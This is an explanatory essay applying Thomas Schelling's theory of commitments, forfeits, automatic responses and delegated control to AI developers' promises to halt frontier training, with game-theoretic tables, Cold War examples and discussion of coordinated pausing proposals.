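# Burning bridges, automatic responses and irreversible commitments, and whether AI developers could make a halt automatic

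## Why giving up options can make a promise believable

In bargaining theory, a commitment is an act that changes a party's own later options or payoffs so that it will carry out a promise or threat. The idea owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2005. Governments, trade unions and companies use commitments to make their promises and threats believable. The idea also applies to promises that AI developers have published since late 2023, including promises to stop work on a model if it becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. Whether a developer can bind itself to such a promise, and how tightly it should, is the kind of problem Schelling studied.

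An extra option never hurts someone who decides alone, since he can ignore it, but it can hurt someone who is bargaining. The other side is trying to predict what he will do, and if he is able to give in, it has a reason to hold out. Schelling (1956) therefore argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay appeared in the *American Economic Review* in June 1956 and was reprinted as a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The scientific background to his Nobel Prize (2005) gives the well-known example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat. Schelling recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he hit on the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Fontaine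 (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, also traces the 1956 essay to bargaining over foreign aid among allies, before Schelling turned to nuclear strategy.

His own example is a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than go without the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller accepts $16,000 if he prefers that to no sale. The forfeit has to be at least $4,000, the difference between the buyer's stated limit and what the house is worth to him. If it were only $3,000, he could pay $16,500 plus the forfeit and still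 come out $500 ahead.

### Threats, promises and credibility

In Schelling's sense, a threat is a declaration that the speaker will respond to an event in a way he would plainly prefer not to if it occurred. A union makes a threat when it says it will hold a long strike over a few cents an hour, because the strike would cost its members more than the few cents are worth. Schelling used "warning" for cases in which the speaker would want to act anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police.

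A promise also commits someone to an action he may later prefer to avoid, but the other party welcomes the action. A borrower who promises to repay, for example, would be richer if he kept the money. Schelling observed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a firm that could not be sued. He suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the second party can choose to enforce or release. A promise to halt AI development fits that definition badly. The public, governments and rival companies may all want the promise kept, but none of them clearly has the power to enforce it or release the developer from it.

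A threat or promise changes behaviour only if it is credible, meaning that others believe it because the speaker would carry it out when the time came. Being sincere when making it is not enough. In Schelling's example, a private citizen who says he will sue after a car accident is less convincing than an insurance company that says the same, because the company has other claims to settle and needs its reputation for going to court. The economist Reinhard Selten later formalised the idea of a credible threat.

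Many promises suffer from time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best when someone makes it but no longer best when they must carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. A government does not want people to build there, so it announces that it will construct no dams or levees to protect them. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the army's engineers then construct the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone use it freely, but if inventors expected that, fewer would invent.

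This argument doesn't assume bad faith or short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott assumed a government whose aims never change and which knows the effects of its actions. It still goes wrong, because when it decides about the levees it treats the houses as given, although people built them in expectation of that decision. By then the expectation has already influenced what people built, so the government has nothing more to gain by honouring its announcement. The same can happen to an AI developer whose managers sincerely mean what they publish.

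### Why a promise to halt comes due at the worst time

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit very large amounts of data. Compute is the computing power this takes or, in business, the chips and data centres that supply it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the approach, gave the example of a model whose advice would give a malicious person without expert training a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer publishes its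 thresholds, and what it will do on reaching them, in a policy called a safety framework. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and that many of the measures are voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The common elements it lists include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do.

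A halt here means a stop to training or using more capable models, for a set time or until stated conditions are met, and the trigger is the observable event that sets it off. When a company writes its framework, a halt is a remote possibility and promising one requires little sacrifice. But the trigger depends on a model's abilities, which are also what customers pay for, so the model that sets it off is likely to be the most valuable one the company has ever had. By then the company will already have bought much of the compute, and rivals may also be close behind. Revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on that company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie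 Endowment primer that in the long run voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Anthropic has since withdrawn a pause commitment.

### What a forfeit changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trigger has fired and that continuing is worth 5 to the developer, while halting is worth 2. If others believed beforehand that the developer would keep its promise to halt, their belief was worth another 4 to it, perhaps because a government gave it more freedom or a rival held back. The developer keeps that 4 whether it continues or halts.

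| What others believed | What the developer does | Payoff with no forfeit | Payoff with a forfeit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will halt | Halts | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| It will halt | Continues | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| It will not halt | Halts | 2 | 2 |
| It will not halt | Continues | 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Without a forfeit, the developer gets 3 more by continuing than by halting, whether or not anyone believed its promise to halt. Everyone can work this out in advance, so nobody believes the promise, and the developer continues and gets 5. It would get 6 if others believed the promise and the developer kept it, but a promise alone can't achieve this, because once others believed it, the developer would continue and get 9.

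Suppose the developer arranges beforehand to lose a sum *F* if it continues after the trigger fires. Breaking a believed promise yields 9 − *F* and keeping it yields 6, so the developer keeps it whenever *F* is greater than 3. With a forfeit of 4, others can see that the developer does better by halting, so they believe the promise. The developer then halts and ends with 6, one more than it had without a promise, and never pays the forfeit. A forfeit of 2 would not work, because breaking the promise would still yield 7. Schelling made the same point with a table of payoffs in which only a penalty greater than 2 can hold a player to his announced choice. A smaller penalty would only leave him worse off, so he does not take it on.

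Halting loses the developer 3. The promise is credible only if the forfeit for breaking it is more than 3, and it is worth making only if others' belief in it is worth more than 3 to the developer. If that belief were worth only 2, a binding promise would leave the developer with 4, instead of the 5 it could have had by promising nothing.

Others also have to know about the forfeit. In the bottom half of the table, nobody expects a halt, perhaps because nobody has noticed or understood the forfeit. The developer then halts to avoid the penalty and ends with 2, far worse than if it had kept its options open. Schelling called such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can plainly see and understand it.

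The forfeit also has to hold when both the developer and its recipient would prefer to cancel it. Once the trigger has fired, the developer would gain 3 by continuing if it could escape the penalty. The recipient gets nothing if the developer halts, so it would be better off accepting 1 or 2 to cancel the agreement. Outsiders who expect such renegotiation, a later agreement to waive or change the terms, will not believe the promise. Schelling saw the same problem with the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. He suggested that the buyer could bet with so many people that bringing them all together to renegotiate would cost too much, or deal with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

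So far the example has assumed that the trigger fires for good reason. Suppose instead that it is a false alarm, and that continuing has turned out to be worth 12 to the developer. With a forfeit of 4, the developer pays it and continues, ending with 12 where a halt would have left it with 6. With a forfeit of 20, it halts and needlessly gives up 10. The smaller forfeit is better in this case, but it is worse if continuing is worth 12 because a truly dangerous model is very profitable and most of the harm would fall on other people. The developer could then pay the smaller forfeit and ignore a correct warning. No single forfeit produces the right decision in both cases if the developer's own gain from continuing is the same in each.

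Economists have met this difficulty in public policy. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, point out that a flat rule against flood relief would also abandon people whose river almost never floods, and that discretion is most valuable when policymakers know least about what is coming. According to the Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), later research on monetary policy focused less on binding rules, because these limit responses to unexpected events, and more on delegating decisions to independent central bankers with a stated goal. AI developers probably face similar uncertainty, since tests for dangerous capabilities are new and can either miss a danger or report one that isn't there. The main difficulty in designing a halt is therefore deciding how binding it can safely be when the judgment that triggers it may be wrong.

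The designer of an automatic halt first chooses whether to remove the option to continue, make the halt follow automatically from a trigger, or give the decision to someone the developer cannot overrule. The designer then has to check that a binding halt would help while rivals remain free to continue, and count the contracts and debts that already commit the developer to keep scaling. Studying how automatic penalties and triggers in other fields worked when they came due helps the designer write the trigger and allow for wrong measurements. The next step is to arrange compute contracts that lapse when the trigger fires, and cryptographic keys or chip licences without which training stops. The designer must also decide how reversible the halt should be, and when the people in charge today may legitimately bind successors who will know more. The same questions can be used to judge the halts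 that AI developers have promised and carried out, and to determine what an automatic halt can and cannot do.

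## Three ways to bind: removing options, automatic responses and handing over control

A developer that pays the forfeit described above is still free to continue. Schelling also studied stronger devices, which make it impossible to back out at all, or to do so in time. Many of his examples come from the Cold War, when the United States promised to fight the Soviet Union over places far from US territory. Nobody doubted that it would defend California. But as Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Soviet leaders could expect it to think again before starting a nuclear war over somewhere else, and to give them "one more chance".

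Each device can prevent this second thought. Burning bridges removes the option to back out, an automatic response follows its trigger without a new decision, and ceding control gives the decision to someone or something that one cannot overrule.

### Removing options

An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, whatever it would prefer, so the enemy has to decide whether to attack people who can only fight. The loss is permanent, so the army can't retreat even when retreat would be wise.

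As with a forfeit, the other side has to learn about the burned bridge in time. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling discussed Japanese railway workers who went on strike in 1957 and sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. A driver could stop his train faster than the strikers could get out of the way, so it was up to him to prevent their deaths. Schelling suggested that the driver could respond by setting the engine to move slowly forward, climbing down where everyone could see him, and getting back on further along. Then only the strikers could prevent the deaths, by standing up. They could defeat this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if they told the driver before he left the cab. If he had already left, both sides would have bound themselves and nobody could stop the train.

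The legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" places responsibility for an accident on whoever could still have avoided it when the other party no longer could. In a conflict where both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to the other. The Greek commander Xenophon, threatened with an attack, placed his men with their backs to a ravine they could not cross. When he had to attack a hill, he left its defenders a way out. Leaving the last chance to an opponent works only if he has somewhere to go, understands his position and is able to stop.

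Unlike a burned bridge, which removes an option physically, the Western garrison in Berlin removed one politically. Its 7,000 American troops could not have defeated the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, and after that the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war. West Berlin also had a clear boundary, which left little room to argue about whether someone had crossed it. The West's commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments chose to interpret their obligation as not requiring them to knock it down, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this. Even when a line is clear, an opponent can advance in steps too small to set off a response. Schelling compared this to a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up,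 then starts to wade.

Removing options can also bind people who never agreed to be bound. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island from which they could not easily withdraw under fire. If the Communists attacked, his troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them. Schelling wrote that almost all American leaders would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island. The Chinese Communists kept up enough military pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat under threat.

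A burned bridge has no trigger, so it can't produce a false alarm or respond to new information.

### Automatic responses

An automatic response leaves the option open until the trigger occurs. One of Schelling's everyday examples is a police officer with numbered tickets that he cannot erase. If he writes down a car's licence number before he speaks to the driver, the driver has no reason to threaten him, because the officer can no longer let the driver off.

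Political leaders have often claimed that a response would be automatic without building anything to make it so. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, the tanks would burn and "our rockets will fly automatically". According to Harriman, Khrushchev's colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba and declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union".

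Someone would still have had to give the order in each case, so each leader was bound mainly by his reputation. Schelling nevertheless argued in *The Art of Commitment* that Kennedy's statement must have made full-scale war somewhat more likely if a single nuclear weapon had exploded in the hemisphere, because officials would have taken the statement as policy. It also fitted badly with the government's existing policy of responding in proportion to the provocation. Its trigger was too broad because it covered even a single missile that Soviet leaders had never meant to fire, when what mattered was whether they had attacked deliberately.

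Some governments have given their forces standing orders that come closer to a truly automatic response. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise if the country came under armed attack, even without a government order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A Swiss order of April 1940 required every soldier to treat any sign that the country would not fight as enemy propaganda. These orders made it harder for an invader to win by capturing or frightening the government, but they would also have led soldiers to ignore a genuine order to stop.

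In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its limit with a thought experiment about a "doomsday machine". A device that could destroy all human life would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer with sensors across the United States. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, it would set off the device and nobody could intervene. The machine would be frightening and entirely credible, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill far too many people.

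In the 1980s the Soviet Union put into service a real system with some of these features, called Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The system's existence is well established, but it is less clear how automatic it was. Former Soviet officers have described a system that leaders had to switch on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the general staff, it gave the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker, who made the final decision. It is unproven whether the system also had a mode that needed no crew. RAND, an American research institute, describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That description could fit a system with or without a crew,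 since the officers in the bunker would not have been national leaders. RAND treats a false indication of attack by the system as one of three main ways in which a nuclear conflict could start inadvertently.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two Russians familiar with Perimeter, have said that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes their account from *Wired* magazine. If the leaders knew that the country could strike back even after a devastating attack, they had less reason to launch in a hurry on a warning that might be wrong. The insiders gave this explanation later, but it would help to explain why the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. The system could calm Soviet leaders without the Americans knowing about it, but it couldn't deter the United States that way.

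### Handing over control

A negotiator who cannot change his position in time does not have to be stubborn to keep the other side from talking him out of it. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer can send an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000. If the directors can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows it, the seller has no reason to ask for more. The American government can use the same method when it negotiates under limits set by Congress and Congress will not meet again in time to change them.

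The seller must know the limit and know that nobody can change it in time. The arrangement fails if the limit is wrong. If the seller would accept no less than $17,000, the agent has to walk away from a house worth $20,000 to his employer. It also fails if the seller has made a similar arrangement. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter. A signed offer binds the sender at once, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then no deal is possible.

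Another method is to choose an agent who will want to carry out the threat. Schelling mentioned giving the power to punish to sadists. In the 1960s some people proposed giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, arguing that they would be less reluctant than Americans to use them, and some French commentators proposed placing their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. But such an agent may carry out the threat when the person who appointed him would have been right to hold back.

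An agent who may use his own judgment, unlike one with fixed instructions, could notice that the trigger has fired by mistake. But Schelling had a strong reason for preferring fixed instructions. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out hurts both sides and achieves nothing, so both will look for an excuse not to. The threatened side can foresee this, so a fully credible threat should leave as little room as possible for discretion in carrying it out. Independent central bankers keep their discretion, but outsiders then have to trust their judgment. The designer of an AI halt must also decide whether giving people the chance to catch a false alarm is worth the risk that they will explain away a real one.

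### The threat that leaves something to chance

None of these devices makes it easy to threaten a disaster that would also destroy the person making the threat. If someone in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other person will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the threat becomes convincing. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, meaning that even the person making it can't be altogether sure whether it will be carried out.

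The risk is credible because a person may accept a small chance of disaster even though he would never choose certain disaster. Once the boat is rocking, he could drown without making any further decision. If he instead said that he had not yet decided whether to tip the boat, the other person could guess that he would prefer to live when the time came.

Schelling's ideal version was a black box containing a roulette wheel. The owner tells the Soviet leaders that the wheel will spin once a day, that on any day it may set off total war, and that he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. Schelling compared the brink of war in real crises to a curved slope that grows steeper further down, where a leader may slip despite his best efforts and drag his opponent with him. People usually picture the brink as a cliff edge, where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

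A threat of this kind also does less damage when it fails. If the threat is a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, there is still a 95% chance that no war follows. Had the threat been certain war, the person who made it would have had to start the war or lose credibility. Avoiding war also does not show that the risk was imaginary, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. But a continuing risk adds up. At 1% a week, the chance of disaster is about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so the opponent must be able to comply quickly.

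Schelling also worked out how large the risk should be if the device may go off by accident. Suppose the opponent gains 1 if he defies the threat without disaster, loses *X* if there is a disaster, and gets zero if he complies. If defiance leads to disaster with probability *p*, it is worth (1 − *p*) − *pX* to him, so he complies if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*).

The person making the threat gains 1 if the opponent complies and loses *Y* in a disaster. Suppose the device may also go off when the opponent is complying, with a probability that is a fraction *a* of *p*. The threat is then worth (1 − *ap*) − *apY*, which is positive only if *p* is less than 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*)). The best choice is the smallest risk that makes the opponent comply.

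As an invented example, let *X* be 19, *Y* be 99 and *a* be one tenth. The opponent complies if the risk is above 5%, and the threat is worth making if the risk is below 10%. A threat with a 6% risk is worth 0.4 to the person who makes it. If he instead makes disaster certain whenever the opponent defies him, the chance of an accident rises to 10% and the threat is worth −9. If *a* is three tenths, the upper limit on the risk falls to about 3.3%. This is below the 5% needed to make the opponent comply, so no threat is worth making.

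A threat should be no stronger than its purpose requires, because the device that carries it out could go off by accident. Without that risk, no threat would be too large as long as people believed it, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. The risk of having to follow through matters even more for a promise to halt AI development. An opponent can avoid the disasters Schelling describes by complying, but a developer that keeps improving its models may reach the trigger even if everyone behaves as it hoped. The developer should therefore expect to halt at some point, and has to choose a halt it could withstand even if the trigger turned out to be wrong.

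### Schelling's reservations

Schelling did not recommend that governments make their gravest decisions automatic. Discussing Khrushchev's rockets in *The Art of Commitment*, he wrote that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence ought to have "something a little less idiosyncratic". A government that has to appear responsible cannot appear impulsive for ever. He wrote that legal arrangements such as the Norwegian and Swiss orders could help deter an attack but could also be "quite dangerous". He argued that a threat to blow up the world would be sane only if the other side was sure to understand the consequences and able to control itself.

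Schelling preferred the naval blockade that Kennedy used to stop further Soviet shipments to Cuba. The navy could take up its position and wait, leaving the next move to the Soviets. Moscow could still order its ships to turn round. If it had been unable to recall them, Schelling wrote, the blockade would have made a clash inevitable. But he also thought the earlier American warnings against placing missiles in Cuba had failed partly because they were not automatic enough.

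Schelling suggested that making the black box more automatic might make it safer. An opponent who knows that nobody can switch it off has less reason to hold out to see whether the owner loses his nerve. This argument depends on the box doing exactly what its owner says it will. Schelling accepted that a government might take irrevocable action on a false alarm, and that beyond some point, reducing that danger would create greater ones.

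### Comparing the devices

The table compares the devices by how easily others can see them, whether anyone can reverse them, whether they depend on a measurement, and what happens if the judgment behind them is wrong. The last column gives a rough counterpart for an AI developer.

| Device | Visibility | Reversibility | Dependence on a measurement | Cost of error | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
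| Burned bridge | High, if the opponent can see the ground | Very low | None once the bridge is gone | No retreat, even when retreat is wise | Giving up the compute needed for a larger model |
| Garrison that cannot retreat | High | Low; withdrawal damages reputation | Some; someone must judge whether an attack has occurred | A war over something of little value | A large forfeit for continuing |
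| Declared automatic response | High, but others may doubt it | Moderate; the speaker can back down at a cost | High | An excessive response, or lost credibility | A published promise to halt at a capability threshold |
| Doomsday machine | High, if its owner reveals it | None | Total | Unlimited | Automatic, permanent deletion of a model's weights |
| Perimeter, as former officers describe it | Low; the Soviet Union kept it secret | Some; a crew makes the final decision | High | Nuclear war, unless the crew recognises the error | A test result that locks training until outside reviewers decide |
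| Agent with fixed instructions | High, if others know the instructions | Low until the principal can change them | Depends on the instructions | A lost deal, or a needless response | An outside key-holder who must withhold a key at a set threshold |
| Threat that leaves something to chance | Moderate; others must estimate the risk | Varies; compliance should end the risk | Low for a roulette wheel, higher for a military alert | A small chance of disaster, which grows with time | Unannounced audits, any of which could lead to a halt |

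## Checking whether a binding halt would help against rivals

Before choosing a device, a developer has to decide whose behaviour the halt should change. It may worry mainly about its own later managers, and a large enough forfeit can restrain them regardless of what rivals do. Or it may want governments to allow it more freedom, or customers to trust it with sensitive work. Unlike governments and customers, rivals compete with the developer, so if they believe the promise they can expect less competition, which some may treat as a chance to stop safely and others as a chance to get ahead.

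### Three games between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to halt or continue without knowing the other's choice. The table shows three well-known games with invented payoffs, A's listed first. In the last three rows, A binds itself beforehand, B sees this, and B then does whatever is best for B.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
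| Both halt | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A continues alone | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| B continues alone | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A binds itself to halt | B continues: 1, 4 | B halts: 4, 4 | B continues: 1, 4 |
| A binds itself to halt if and only if B halts | Both halt: 3, 3 | Both halt: 4, 4 | Both halt: 3, 3, if B believes A would otherwise continue |
| A binds itself to continue | B continues: 2, 2 | B continues: 2, 2 | B halts: 4, 1 |

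In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by continuing, whether or not the other halts. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the other continues. So both continue and get 2, although both would prefer a joint halt, which would give them 3 each. If A binds itself to halt, B still continues because it prefers 4 to 3, and A gets 1. Making A's promise more credible doesn't help A, because it only makes B more certain of getting 4.

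In the assurance game, each developer would like to be ahead but would prefer a joint halt, perhaps because it thinks the next model is too dangerous for anyone to build yet. B wants to halt if A halts and to continue if A continues. If B thinks A will halt with probability *q*, halting is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to B and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so B halts if *q* is more than one half. A binding halt by A raises *q* to 1, so B halts too and both developers get 4. This is the only one of the three games in which an unconditional binding halt succeeds, though a non-binding promise could also be enough if B thinks A is more likely than not to keep it.

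Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses. In the AI version, a race between two developers is the worst outcome for both, perhaps because haste would make a disaster likely. Each would rather fall behind than join a race, so B does the opposite of whatever it expects from A. If A binds itself to halt, B continues and gets 4. If A binds itself to continue, B gets 1 by halting and 0 by continuing, so it halts. Burning bridges therefore helps whichever developer first commits itself to continuing, for example by buying compute that it cannot resell and publicizing the purchase. If both do this before either hears of the other's purchase, both get 0, much like Schelling's two bargainers whose signed offers crossed in the post.

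It is hard to tell whether real developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because players in an assurance game who distrust each other behave as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Developers could face that pressure in either game. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and that no developer did. He explains that none could be confident the others would follow, which is how players reason in an assurance game. But he also quotes earlier researchers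 who describe a race in which each developer believes it gains by defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma. One developer's binding halt might lead the others to halt too if Felstead is right about confidence, but it would only give them the lead if the earlier researchers are right.

### Promising to halt only if a rival does

A's promise to halt if and only if B halts works in the prisoner's dilemma because it removes B's chance to continue alone. B must then choose between a joint halt, worth 3, and a race, worth 2. A doesn't need to bind itself to continue if B continues, because it would get 2 by continuing and only 1 by halting. In Schelling's terms, that part of the promise is a warning. A does need to bind itself to halt if B halts, because it could then get 4 by continuing instead of 3 by halting. A forfeit of more than 1 for continuing would be enough.

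In chicken the same promise is more dangerous. A has to convince B that it would race if B did, even though racing would leave A with 0 and halting would give it 1. If B has already committed to racing, A's conditional promise brings about the outcome both most wanted to avoid.

Two developers can also each promise to halt only if the other does, and then both keep racing because neither halts first. To start the halt, someone has to set a common date or one developer has to halt first for a short time.

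Each developer also has to know that the other has really stopped. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) describes the same difficulty in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that agree to limit production. Each member can profit by secretly pumping more while the others keep to their quotas, and large producers outside the group are not bound by the agreement.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a rough estimate of how quickly inspectors would have to catch cheating. Suppose the developers plan to halt for 12 months and earn the payoffs in the table every month. B secretly continues from the start, inspectors catch it after *d* months, and then A starts again too. B gets 4*d* + 2(12 − *d*), compared with 36 for halting as agreed, so it gains by cheating if inspectors need more than six months. Even fast inspections deter cheating less near a fixed end date. If inspectors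 need two months, B gains by cheating once fewer than four months remain, because it has little of the joint halt left to lose. A penalty that still applied after the halt ended would remove this temptation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Governments that distrust each other would want more than this kind of access. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and prohibit groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored buildings.

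In June 2026 Anthropic, which has withdrawn an earlier pause commitment, wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if systems existed to verify what others were doing and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This offer states an expectation, sets no penalty for failing to follow through, and requires nothing of the company while those systems do not exist. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business's *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, said the company wanted people to discuss an option that it did not plan to take. Evaluators with real access are some evidence against him, since they would make the condition easier to meet. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful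 AI first. Anthropic can hold both positions if it doubts that Chinese developers would ever join a pause it could verify, but then nobody should expect the offer to lead to a pause.

### The case for and against halting alone

The main argument against halting alone is that rivals with weaker safeguards would take the lead. Anthropic's June essay, which Felstead quotes, argues that one company's pause would change who is in front without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. It adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries could enforce the pause worldwide.

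This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it. Felstead points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful. An outsider who hears the argument from four companies has no easy way to tell which of them, if any, is justified in making it.

Those who favour moving first reply that a halt can show that halting is feasible. Amodei makes a similar case, which he calls a "Race to the Top", for safe practices in general. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and a rival would have to give up far more to copy a halt than to copy most of the practices that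 attract staff.

Still, one developer's example can change the game if it changes what people expect of everyone else. Suppose that after A halts, customers, employees and governments turn against any developer that continues alone, reducing the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2.5. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, and B prefers to halt.

A country could also halt to show another that it is serious. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks development should resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland, who works at the forecasting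 group AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Because he thinks an agreement with China is necessary anyway, giving up part of the lead to get one seems a smaller loss to him than to someone who hopes a domestic slowdown will be enough.

His plan is conditional, which makes it much less risky. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game but doesn't know whether B has the same payoffs or those of a prisoner's dilemma. If A does nothing, both will continue. Let *r* be the probability that B would follow A's halt. An unconditional halt is worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*) to A, which beats the 2 it gets from racing only if *r* is more than one third. Now suppose A halts for a quarter of the period and resumes if B has not joined. If B doesn't join, A gets 1 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, or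 1.75 on average. This trial halt is better than racing if *r* is more than one ninth. The calculation assumes that A can recover from a short delay, which may be false if AI systems are rapidly improving their successors.

Small steps are easier for a developer to take alone, but they also delay progress less. Amodei has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if developers kept up this practice throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

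### Coordinated pausing

The most developed conditional scheme predates most of this debate. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that a dangerous result at one developer should stop similar work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
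3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably under the eye of an outside body.
5. Developers resume only when they meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that stopped them.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, authorise a single auditor to test all their models and tell them when to stop, or obey a law. They prefer the shared auditor for the near term and a legal requirement eventually. Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start, but nothing enforces it. A contract would carry penalties, but a developer could pay them and continue, as in the forfeit example. With a shared auditor, no developer would have to halt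 first, because the auditor would tell them all to stop at the same time.

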